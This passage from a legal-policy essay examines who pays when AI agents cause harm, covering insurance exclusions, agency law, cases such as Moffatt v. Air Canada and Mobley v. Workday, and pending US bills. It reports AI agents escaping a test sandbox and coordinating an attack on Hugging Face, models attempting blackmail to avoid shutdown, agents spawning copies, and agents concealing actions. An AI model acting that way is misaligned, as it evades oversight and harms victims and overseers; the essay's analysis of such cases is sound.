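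How much an insurer improves safety also depends on how it gets its information. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor their driving in return for possible discounts. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer under monitoring. The insurer could measure their driving directly, whereas cyber insurers mostly relied on what customers told them.

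The size of the possible loss also affects how much effort an insurer makes, because an expensive inspection may be worthwhile for one large policy but not for each of a thousand small ones. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, insurance seemed to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks, but it helped little with frequent small releases and sometimes made them worse.

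An insurer of AI agents could work more like the car insurers if deployers shared their activity logs. In the flood example, the insurer could see which reports the agent closed and whether anyone opened them afterward, but not how carefully they read them.

### Insurers exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, gave insurers three optional clauses for removing this cover. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage that a business causes to others. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler 2026) gives Verisk's description of each clause.

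| Clause | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

ISO defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. An AI agent built on a language model would normally fit it. Under CG 40 47, the property company's insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the flooded shop. The company might reply that the damage arose out of a leaking pipe. Lyons expects many disputes over what the exclusions cover.

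Some insurers have written even broader exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI*, a report by the think tank CSIS (2026), describes an exclusion W.R. Berkley proposed that would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover because a plaintiff said AI was involved, even if it wasn't. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

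*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO clauses or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026.

These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO clauses told Jergler he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

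Estimates of how often regulators approve the exclusions also vary. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by a trade association of insurance agents, puts the approval rate at just over 41% and the rejection rate at less than 1%. The two counts may cover different insurers or treat undecided requests differently, but both suggest that regulators rarely reject the exclusions.

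An exclusion can encourage supervision, since it puts a deployer with enough assets back in the first row of the table. But a deployer that doesn't know about the exclusion will supervise as if it were insured. If the deployer has few assets, the exclusion does little to encourage supervision and may leave the victim unpaid.

ISO may soon go further. CSIS reports that in July 2026 it confirmed it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

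### Policies for AI agents

A few insurers have started selling the cover that others are removing. CSIS describes several of these products:

- Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI system misses it.
- Armilla sells policies backed by two insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, Chaucer and Axis Capital. They cover poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
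- AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per customer. It has also written a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1.
- Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 for lawsuits against medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI.

Munich Re's approach links the price most directly to performance, because the insurer has to assess the AI system before agreeing on a target. It suits tasks with a clear right answer, such as screening mortgages, for which Munich Re insures an AI tool it has evaluated. A target error rate would be harder to set for an AI agent that answers emails, books plumbers and negotiates refunds.

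A standard such as AIUC-1 could reduce the cost of inspection, because insurers could use one audit of a widely used AI agent to help set premiums for all its customers. But they would learn little from the audit about how each customer supervises the agent. The audit's value would also depend on who pays when a certified agent causes harm. A company that sets the standard and shares those losses has reason to make it strict, whereas one that earns mainly from selling certificates may prefer a standard that more customers can pass.

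Larger insurers are taking part too. Before offering cover, Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI. That gives customers a reason to prepare good answers, but so did cyber insurers' questionnaires. AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber insurance in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a property company that buys an AI agent from a supplier would not qualify.

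Insurers publish little about the prices or sales of these policies, so it is hard to tell how many deployers have bought one or whether better supervision earns a discount. Demand seems to be high. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Cover for an excluded risk can still be hard to replace. In August 2026, Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no state-licensed insurer sold a policy replacing the cover that contractors were losing.

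### Can insurers put a price on supervision?

Insurers still know little about how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data", according to CSIS. Insurers could not always tell whether a customer used AI at all.

Insurers can learn little from past losses about the risk of any one use of AI, because the claims are so different in kind. The losses range from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer of property companies needs to know how often an AI agent closes the wrong repair report, which it can't learn from either case.

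Even with good records, an insurer would need time to learn whether supervision works. Suppose it covers 1,000 property companies, and half of them pay someone to read the closed reports. Suppose also that the half that checks causes a total of five floods in an average year, and the other half causes ten. In any given year, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that the half that checks will cause at least as many floods as the other. Several years of claims would make the difference clear, but by then the supplier may have replaced the AI model.

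So AI insurers probably can't yet set accurate discounts for most kinds of supervision. They can still require a few basic precautions, such as a limit on what an AI agent can spend, if they can check these cheaply. They could also get some of the missing data from tests instead of waiting for accidents. For example, an insurer could give an AI agent 10,000 invented repair reports and count how many leaks it misses with and without a person checking its work.

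Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make this effort. They expect competition for customers to discourage insurers from paying for technical assessments, as it did in cyber insurance. Trout is more hopeful about specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders and so have a direct reason to prevent losses. AIUC would benefit if more companies bought AI insurance, but critics of regulation by insurance also accept that specialists can be effective.

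### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. If the 1,000 property companies all pay $20,000 for full cover, the insurer collects $20 million a year. Without any checks, it can expect about 20 floods a year, which would cost about $20 million in total. If the floods are unrelated, it will almost never have to pay for more than 40 in a year.

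Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a bad update makes every AI agent ignore leaks. The average loss is still $20 million a year. But in a year with a bad update, the insurer owes $1 billion and has collected only $20 million in premiums.

Capping each policy at $1 million would not help, because a thousand such claims still add up to $1 billion. The insurer could take fewer customers who use the same model, but it would have to know which model each customer's AI agent runs on. It could also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, though a reinsurer that covers many such insurers faces the same problem. Excluding AI from its policies is simpler. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

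The example is extreme, since customers give their AI agents different instructions and may install updates at different times. But in 2024 a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world at once.

Deployers could limit such losses by supervising their agents. A company whose staff read the closed reports might notice the leaks even if the model had failed at every company using it, so an insurer worried about a shared failure has more reason to insist on human checks. A second AI system built on the same model would be a less useful check because it might make the same mistake.

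Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses when a single event could ruin them, as with nuclear power plants. Preventing losses is easier with a few large customers. An insurer of the model's developer could concentrate on testing one model, while an insurer of 1,000 deployers would also have to check how each of them used it. But insurers have offered developers only limited cover so far. According to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS, OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025. That is less than a third of the cost of the bad update in the example.

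## Who answers for an AI agent under the law of 2026

Contracts and insurance can only move a loss that the law has already placed on someone. When an AI agent causes harm, courts mostly have to decide who is liable using rules written for people and ordinary products.

### An agent in law has to be a person

An agency relationship takes two persons, because one has to ask the other to act and the other has to agree. A company counts as a person for this purpose, but software doesn't. The official comments to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system is legally property. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it.

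An AI agent isn't an agent in law, which in some cases makes the deployer's liability easier to prove. Krakauer had to show that SSN was Dish's agent. If Dish had used an AI agent to call him, the call would have been Dish's own, and Dish could not have blamed an independent contractor. Jerry Clark, the hearing-aid seller, escaped liability for most of his faxes because the firm he hired had ignored his instructions. If Clark had told an AI agent to send 100 faxes and it had sent 4,849, he would probably have owed $500 for each fax.

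In other cases the same rule leaves a gap. If an employee of the property company carelessly closes the report of the leaking pipe, the owner of the flooded shop can prove that the employee was negligent, and the company has to pay however careful it was. But an AI agent can't be negligent, because the law expects care only from persons. The shop owner would have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, limiting or watching the agent, or that the supplier sold a defective product. If both firms took reasonable care and the agent closed the report anyway, the shop owner may get nothing. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in such cases, since reasonable care may not eliminate the risk.

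Whether the deployer's position becomes simpler or a gap opens depends mainly on how much fault the law requires.

| What the law requires | If an employee or contractor did it | If an AI agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, as with contracts and unlawful robocalls | The claimant must link that person to the company through agency or employment | The act is the company's own |
| Carelessness, as with most accidents | An employee's carelessness is enough | The claimant must prove the company's own carelessness, or a defect in the product |
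| Intent, as with hacking | An employee's intent can count as the company's | Some person must have intended it |

Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user may not be directly liable, because copyright law requires a deliberate act of copying. Mukherjee and Chang think vicarious liability would fail too, because the user lacks the right and ability to supervise what the AI agents do. This second argument is less convincing, because a deployer that can restrict an AI agent's access or switch it off has a good deal of control, even if it can't predict each step.

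Under one proposal, courts would examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards for evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and guarded against. This could reveal carelessness that the system's autonomy would otherwise hide, but it would not help a victim if everyone had been careful.

The security expert Schneier (2026) proposes in *AI and Liability* that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that a company is liable for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce, and should remain liable if it replaces them with AI. A court could apply this to the flood by asking whether a human clerk who closed the same report would have been negligent. The comparison is harder when an AI agent makes a mistake no person would make, or does in a minute what would take a clerk a month.

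### Contracts made by software

Contract law dealt with automated transactions long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. So if the property company's AI agent accepts a plumber's quote overnight, the company generally can't refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee had seen the quote.

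The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because the Act's official comments treat such an agent as a tool of the party that uses it. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, though they foresaw that some might one day act autonomously.

The Act gives little guidance on what happens when software doesn't follow its instructions. Suppose an AI agent is authorized to spend up to $2,000 but agrees to a $20,000 repair. If a human buyer had done this, the plumber could argue that the buyer had apparent authority. A court might also hold the company to an AI agent's order by treating it as the company's own, at least if the plumber had no reason to suspect a mistake.

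Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large online platforms to let consumers shop through AI agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not settle when an AI agent legally binds its user or who bears the loss if the agent acts without authorization. The firm imagines a user who asks an agent for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

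### Answers from Air Canada and Google

The best-known case about a chatbot is a small claim against Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not give the discount after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

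In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal also saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the site against another.

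The tribunal held Air Canada directly liable for failing to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not need to decide whether software can be an agent in law. It didn't say what reasonable care would have involved, and Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked. Deployers can learn from the case that they may have to pay for wrong answers, but not how much testing would be enough. The decision does not bind other courts.

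In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows above search results. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier reports that the court rejected both defenses and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This too is direct liability, because the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than another website's.

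The number of possible claims is very large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. At more than five trillion searches a year, that would mean some 16,000 wrong summaries a second. Most are harmless, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

Google both develops and deploys its summaries, so the Munich court did not have to choose between developer and deployer. In the flood case, a court might have to divide responsibility between the property company and its supplier.

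### When the supplier is the agent in law

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's role. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its software rejected more than 100 of his applications. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

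US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, a term that can include their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent, because Mobley had alleged that employers delegated part of the hiring decision to it. He said the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than a spreadsheet does when it sorts a list by the employer's criteria. Lin also saw no good reason to treat software's decisions differently from people's, because doing so could make the discrimination laws largely useless.

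In this case the legal agent is the company Workday, and the software is only the tool it uses to do the work. Workday's liability would also be direct, because Mobley argues that Workday itself discriminated while doing the employers' work, not that it must answer for an employer's wrong. The employers could still be liable for their own hiring decisions, but Mobley did not sue them.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026 the court rejected another attempt by Workday to have parts of the case dismissed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose a California company to the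 laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

If Lin's reasoning holds, other suppliers could be liable directly to people they have no contract with, and a liability cap in their contracts with deployers would not protect them. But the reasoning depends on how discrimination laws define an employer, so it would not help the owner of the flooded shop, who has no similar statute to rely on.

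### An AI agent that shops

The decisions about Air Canada and Google concern what an AI system told people, but *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about an AI agent's actions. Perplexity sells a web browser called Comet, whose AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop this, then sued in November 2025.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Comet from Amazon customers' accounts, finding that Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Customers had given Comet permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

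The judge treated Comet's visits as Perplexity's own, so the claim is for direct liability. Intent was easy to find because Perplexity had designed Comet to shop on such sites and kept going after Amazon objected. Intent is much harder to find when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

### Three rules already on the books

#### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, including deployers. Under this law, Air Canada could not have claimed that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

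AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, however. The claimant still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was only partly to blame. If the flood happened in Los Angeles, the property company couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI agent closed the report on its own, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent carefully and had no reason to expect the mistake. The law therefore leaves the gap for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

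#### Artificial voices on the phone

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA. A company that uses one in a call therefore generally needs the recipient's consent. Without it, the company can owe the usual $500 a call under section 227(b).

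The League of Women Voters and several voters sued the political consultant behind the calls and companies that helped transmit them, partly under the TCPA. Those calls played a recording. An AI agent that holds a conversation also has an artificial voice, so the same rule should apply to it. Since *McLaughlin*, however, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA.

A claimant can recover the basic $500 without proving fault, so there is no gap here. But the claimant must still show who made the call. Under the FCC's 2013 ruling, the caller is whoever takes the steps needed to physically place the call. If Dish loaded a list into its own software and started the calls, Dish would be the caller. If a supplier chose the numbers and ran the AI agent on its own computers, the supplier might be the caller, and the claimant would then have to prove that the supplier was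 Dish's agent. A company could therefore revive the old disputes about agency by buying calls as a service.

#### The EU's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it took reasonable care. A court deciding whether an AI product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale, and the manufacturer stays responsible for later updates under its control. The court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology makes it too hard to prove. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

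The Directive puts this liability mainly on developers. A business that only uses an AI agent doesn't count as its manufacturer, although one that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market may. People can claim only for injury, lost data and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for business. The owner of the flooded shop would probably have no claim for ruined stock, but a tenant upstairs could claim for a ruined sofa. Krakauer would have no claim either, because a nuisance call causes no damage that the Directive covers.

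National law still governs claims that a deployer was careless. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove when AI caused the harm. (The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight is a matter of regulation, not of compensation.)

### Liability instead of new rules

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment meant to be isolated. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 agents coordinated over an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. The incident made liability a prominent issue in Washington.

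The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

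FTC chair Andrew Ferguson takes a similar view. At a Reuters event on September 25, he said new laws should wait until the existing ones had proved insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, because it helps companies avoid blame. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

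Ferguson's comparison matches the Restatement's. It works for an AI agent that makes the calls its deployer ordered, but is less useful for the Hugging Face attack, which nobody ordered.

Bessent and Ferguson also seem to have different defendants in mind. Bessent would hold the creators liable, while Ferguson would blame whoever gives a tool its instructions, which points to the deployer or the user. In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the agency was punishing a developer for what its customers might do. The FTC cancelled the settlement after he became chair. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for dangerous products and deployers for dangerous uses, but courts would still have to decide whether the product or its use caused a particular accident.

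Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what the AI agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. Such logs could help the FTC decide whom to blame.

By the end of September the FTC was reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair the harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify what would happen to developers that failed to comply. She quotes Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security, who called it "unsettled" whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility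 for what they tell the models to do.

### The intent gap in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. A person who orders an AI agent to break into a bank's computers has that intent and uses the AI agent as an instrument. But if someone asks for a market report and the AI agent breaks into a competitor's server to find the figures, neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in, and software can't have a guilty mind. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to prove the same intent.

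Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on September 30. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston put it more starkly, saying that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

That is plausible for hacking law but too broad for every kind of claim. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thought state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable. Hugging Face, for instance, might argue that OpenAI was careless in isolating its tests, a claim that would not require proof of intent. But courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

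If an AI system has no guilty mind, prosecutors may instead charge the person closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang note that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors did charge the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was supposed to watch the road, but Uber had decided how to test the car and how many people to put in it.

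### What Congress might change

Several bills would change who is liable. The table gives the main rule in each, and their sponsors generally aim at the developer first.

| Bill | Status | When a developer is liable | When a deployer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to committee | For careless design or warnings, for a broken warranty, and strictly for a dangerous defect | If it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product, or stands in for a developer that can't be made to pay |
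| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced on October 1, 2026 | For hacking, if it knew or should have known what its AI agent could do and lacked reasonable safeguards | For hacking, if it knew its AI agent would recklessly cause damage |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Draft released on October 7, 2026 | For harm, even if it took reasonable care | The draft is aimed at developers |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Discussion draft from March 2026 | For breaching a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | For breaching a similar duty |

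#### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) treats AI systems as products and counts financial and reputational injury as harm, along with physical damage. A claimant who alleges careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, but a court can infer a defect if the accident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause.

Deployers are liable under the Act in far fewer situations. If the owner of the flooded shop sued both firms under the Act and the supplier could pay, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the property company unless the company had modified or misused the AI agent. Using the AI agent as its developer intended is not misuse, and failing to read the closed reports would not in itself make the property company liable.

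If the supplier was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the property company could owe everything the supplier would have owed. It could then seek repayment from the supplier, but a bankrupt supplier is unlikely to have the money. This rule protects victims when a developer can't be made to pay, and it gives deployers a reason to check a supplier's finances.

The Act would also forbid contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability to a deployer. Courts would have to decide whether the supplier's $50,000 cap is unreasonable.

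State law would remain in force unless it conflicted with the Act, and states could adopt stronger protections. So the shop owner could probably still sue the property company for careless supervision under state law, although the company would argue that the suit conflicted with the protection Congress had given deployers. It is also unclear whether the shop could sue under the Act if a company owned it, because the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses but its list of who may sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers.

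#### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act would address the intent gap by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate standards for operators and developers. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

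On this account, the developer's standard is close to negligence, while the operator is liable only if it knew about the danger. A deployer that never asked what its AI agent could do might be safer from liability than one that tested it and found a risk, which is the same reward for ignorance that Blackmun criticized in the ASME case. Roll Call instead describes the standards as reckless design for AI firms and reckless deployment for users. If recklessness is enough, a deployer could be liable for ignoring obvious warnings.

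The bill's formal status is unclear. According to Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, the senators "announced" the legislation on October 1, while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. The bill would cover only hacking, so it would not help Krakauer or the owner of the flooded shop.

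#### The two drafts

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is meant to help outsiders harmed by an AI system sue its developer. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This would let victims get compensation for accidents that no one could have prevented, because they would no longer have to prove carelessness. But it could also make a developer pay for harm that depended heavily on the access and instructions a deployer gave the AI agent.

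Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft is the only one of the four that would impose a general duty of care on deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The property company might breach that duty by having nobody read the closed reports, but the shop owner would still have to prove that the flood was foreseeable.

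Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Until Congress acts, the property company's liability for the flood depends mainly on state negligence law, under which a court would decide how much supervision a reasonable deployer would have provided.

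## Whether liability would make deployers supervise AI agents

Suppose the law made the property company pay whenever its AI agent caused a flood. Whether the company would then supervise the agent depends on the same five premises that apply to telemarketers and waste haulers. Some of these premises hold better for software than for people, and others hold less well.

### What a deployer can control

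A deployer can enforce limits on an AI agent that an employer can't enforce on a person. The London omnibus driver could ignore the rules on his card. The property company can deny its AI agent permission to close any report that mentions water, and if the permission system works, the agent can't close one. The company can also test the agent in ways nobody could test a clerk, for example by running a hundred copies on the same invented reports.

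But the company can't retrain the underlying model, and it can't motivate an AI agent with pay or threats. A telemarketer that loses its commission has a reason to change its calls, but an AI agent has no wages or assets to lose, so a lawsuit can affect its conduct only through the people who build it, set it up or watch it. Kolt adds that financial incentives often don't address the cause of an AI agent's mistakes. They suit a person who could do the job properly but would rather not, while an agent that misreads a report usually lacks competence.

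The AI agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. If it sorts 500 reports a day and a person needs a minute to read each one, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours. The company would do better to have someone read only the closed reports, or to cap how many the AI agent can close in a day. Unlike an off switch, a cap limits the damage the AI agent can do before anyone notices a mistake.

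The off switch may also be less useful than it looks. Kolt points out that stopping an AI agent can be expensive once a business depends on it, and that some AI agents may be able to resist. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. Software that sorts repair requests is unlikely to do that. A more ordinary problem is that an AI agent may start other AI agents to do part of its work, and the deployer would have to stop those too.

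### Who keeps the records

To find out which retailer had made an illegal call, Dish's staff had to set up a sting with a credit card. An AI agent can record every number it dials. Kolt considers such automatic records an advantage of AI agents over human ones, although an AI agent's written account of its reasoning may not match how it reached a decision.

Automatic records also change the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified, that monitoring creates evidence against the firm. If a log exists whether or not anyone reads it, reading it adds little to the firm's risk of being caught. Suppose the owner of the flooded shop can trace the flood to the AI agent 90% of the time if the log survives and 30% of the time if it doesn't. As before, paying someone $4,000 a year to read the closed reports cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 flood from 2% to 1%.

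| What the property company does | Chance of a flood | Chance of tracing it | Expected liability | Total with cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the logs and checks nothing | 2% | 30% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Keeps the logs and checks nothing | 2% | 90% | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Keeps the logs and checks closed reports | 1% | 90% | $9,000 | $13,000 |

A company will pay for the checks if it has to keep its logs, but if it is free to delete them, it will do that instead. Automatic records therefore help only if a deployer would lose something by not having them. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that a deployer without records often would, because it would find it hard to show that it had been careful.

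Tracing is much harder when many AI agents work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and enlists some cheap open-source ones. Three months later the FBI calls, because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use that network.

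Arbel and colleagues call a link between each action and a responsible human "thin identity." They expect people to resist creating such links, since anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability and would rather be hard to find. The story is invented, but hundreds of AI agents did take part in the Hugging Face attack. In that case, however, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

An AI agent might even hide its own actions. If it is built to serve its deployer, and the deployer's liability is the only legal consequence it considers, concealing a harmful act can serve the deployer as well as avoiding it. A human employee is also personally liable, and so has a further reason to avoid causing harm. One remedy is to build AI agents that treat legal prohibitions as limits even when no one is likely to sue the deployer. Only the developer can do most of that work, so deployer liability would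 help mainly by leading deployers to choose such agents.

### When checking no longer pays

At present, the property company's checks cost $4,000 a year and reduce expected damages by $10,000. If the supplier improved the AI agent so that the chance of a flood fell from 2% to 0.2%, the same checks would reduce expected damages by only $1,000. The company would sensibly stop checking, and expected damages would be $2,000 a year, far less than the $10,000 it expects now with checks.

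A deployer that stops supervising may be responding correctly to liability, but it may also be finding supervision too difficult. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. A second AI system could monitor the agent more cheaply, but it might fail too, and people who trusted it would probably have stopped checking the agent themselves.

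### A model of operator liability

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyze when a liable user will check an AI system's output and when it is better to make the developer pay. The user, whom they call the operator, is an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, who gets advice from the AI and then makes the decision.

In a simple example, an engineer can use a proven design or a new one. The proven design never causes harm and earns nothing extra. The new design earns an extra $4,000 but has a 30% chance of being flawed. A flawed design does $20,000 of harm to someone else and costs the engineer $4,000 in lost reputation. (The values come from an illustration by De Chiara and colleagues, read here as thousands of dollars.) With no further information, the new design isn't worth using, because the expected combined loss is $7,200 (30% of $24,000),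 which is more than the $4,000 gain.

The engineer can buy an AI system that recommends one of the designs. Its reliability is the probability that it works from sound information, in which case its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is correct half the time. An AI system that is 50% reliable is therefore right 75% of the time.

If the AI recommends the new design, the engineer can spend $200 to check the recommendation. The check detects 80% of hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. An engineer who detects a hallucination goes back to the proven design.

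#### What the engineer does

If the engineer is liable for the harm, the best choice depends on the AI's reliability. With these numbers, the formulas give three ranges:

- Below about 14%, the engineer doesn't use the AI.
- Between 14% and 89%, the engineer checks every recommendation of the new design.
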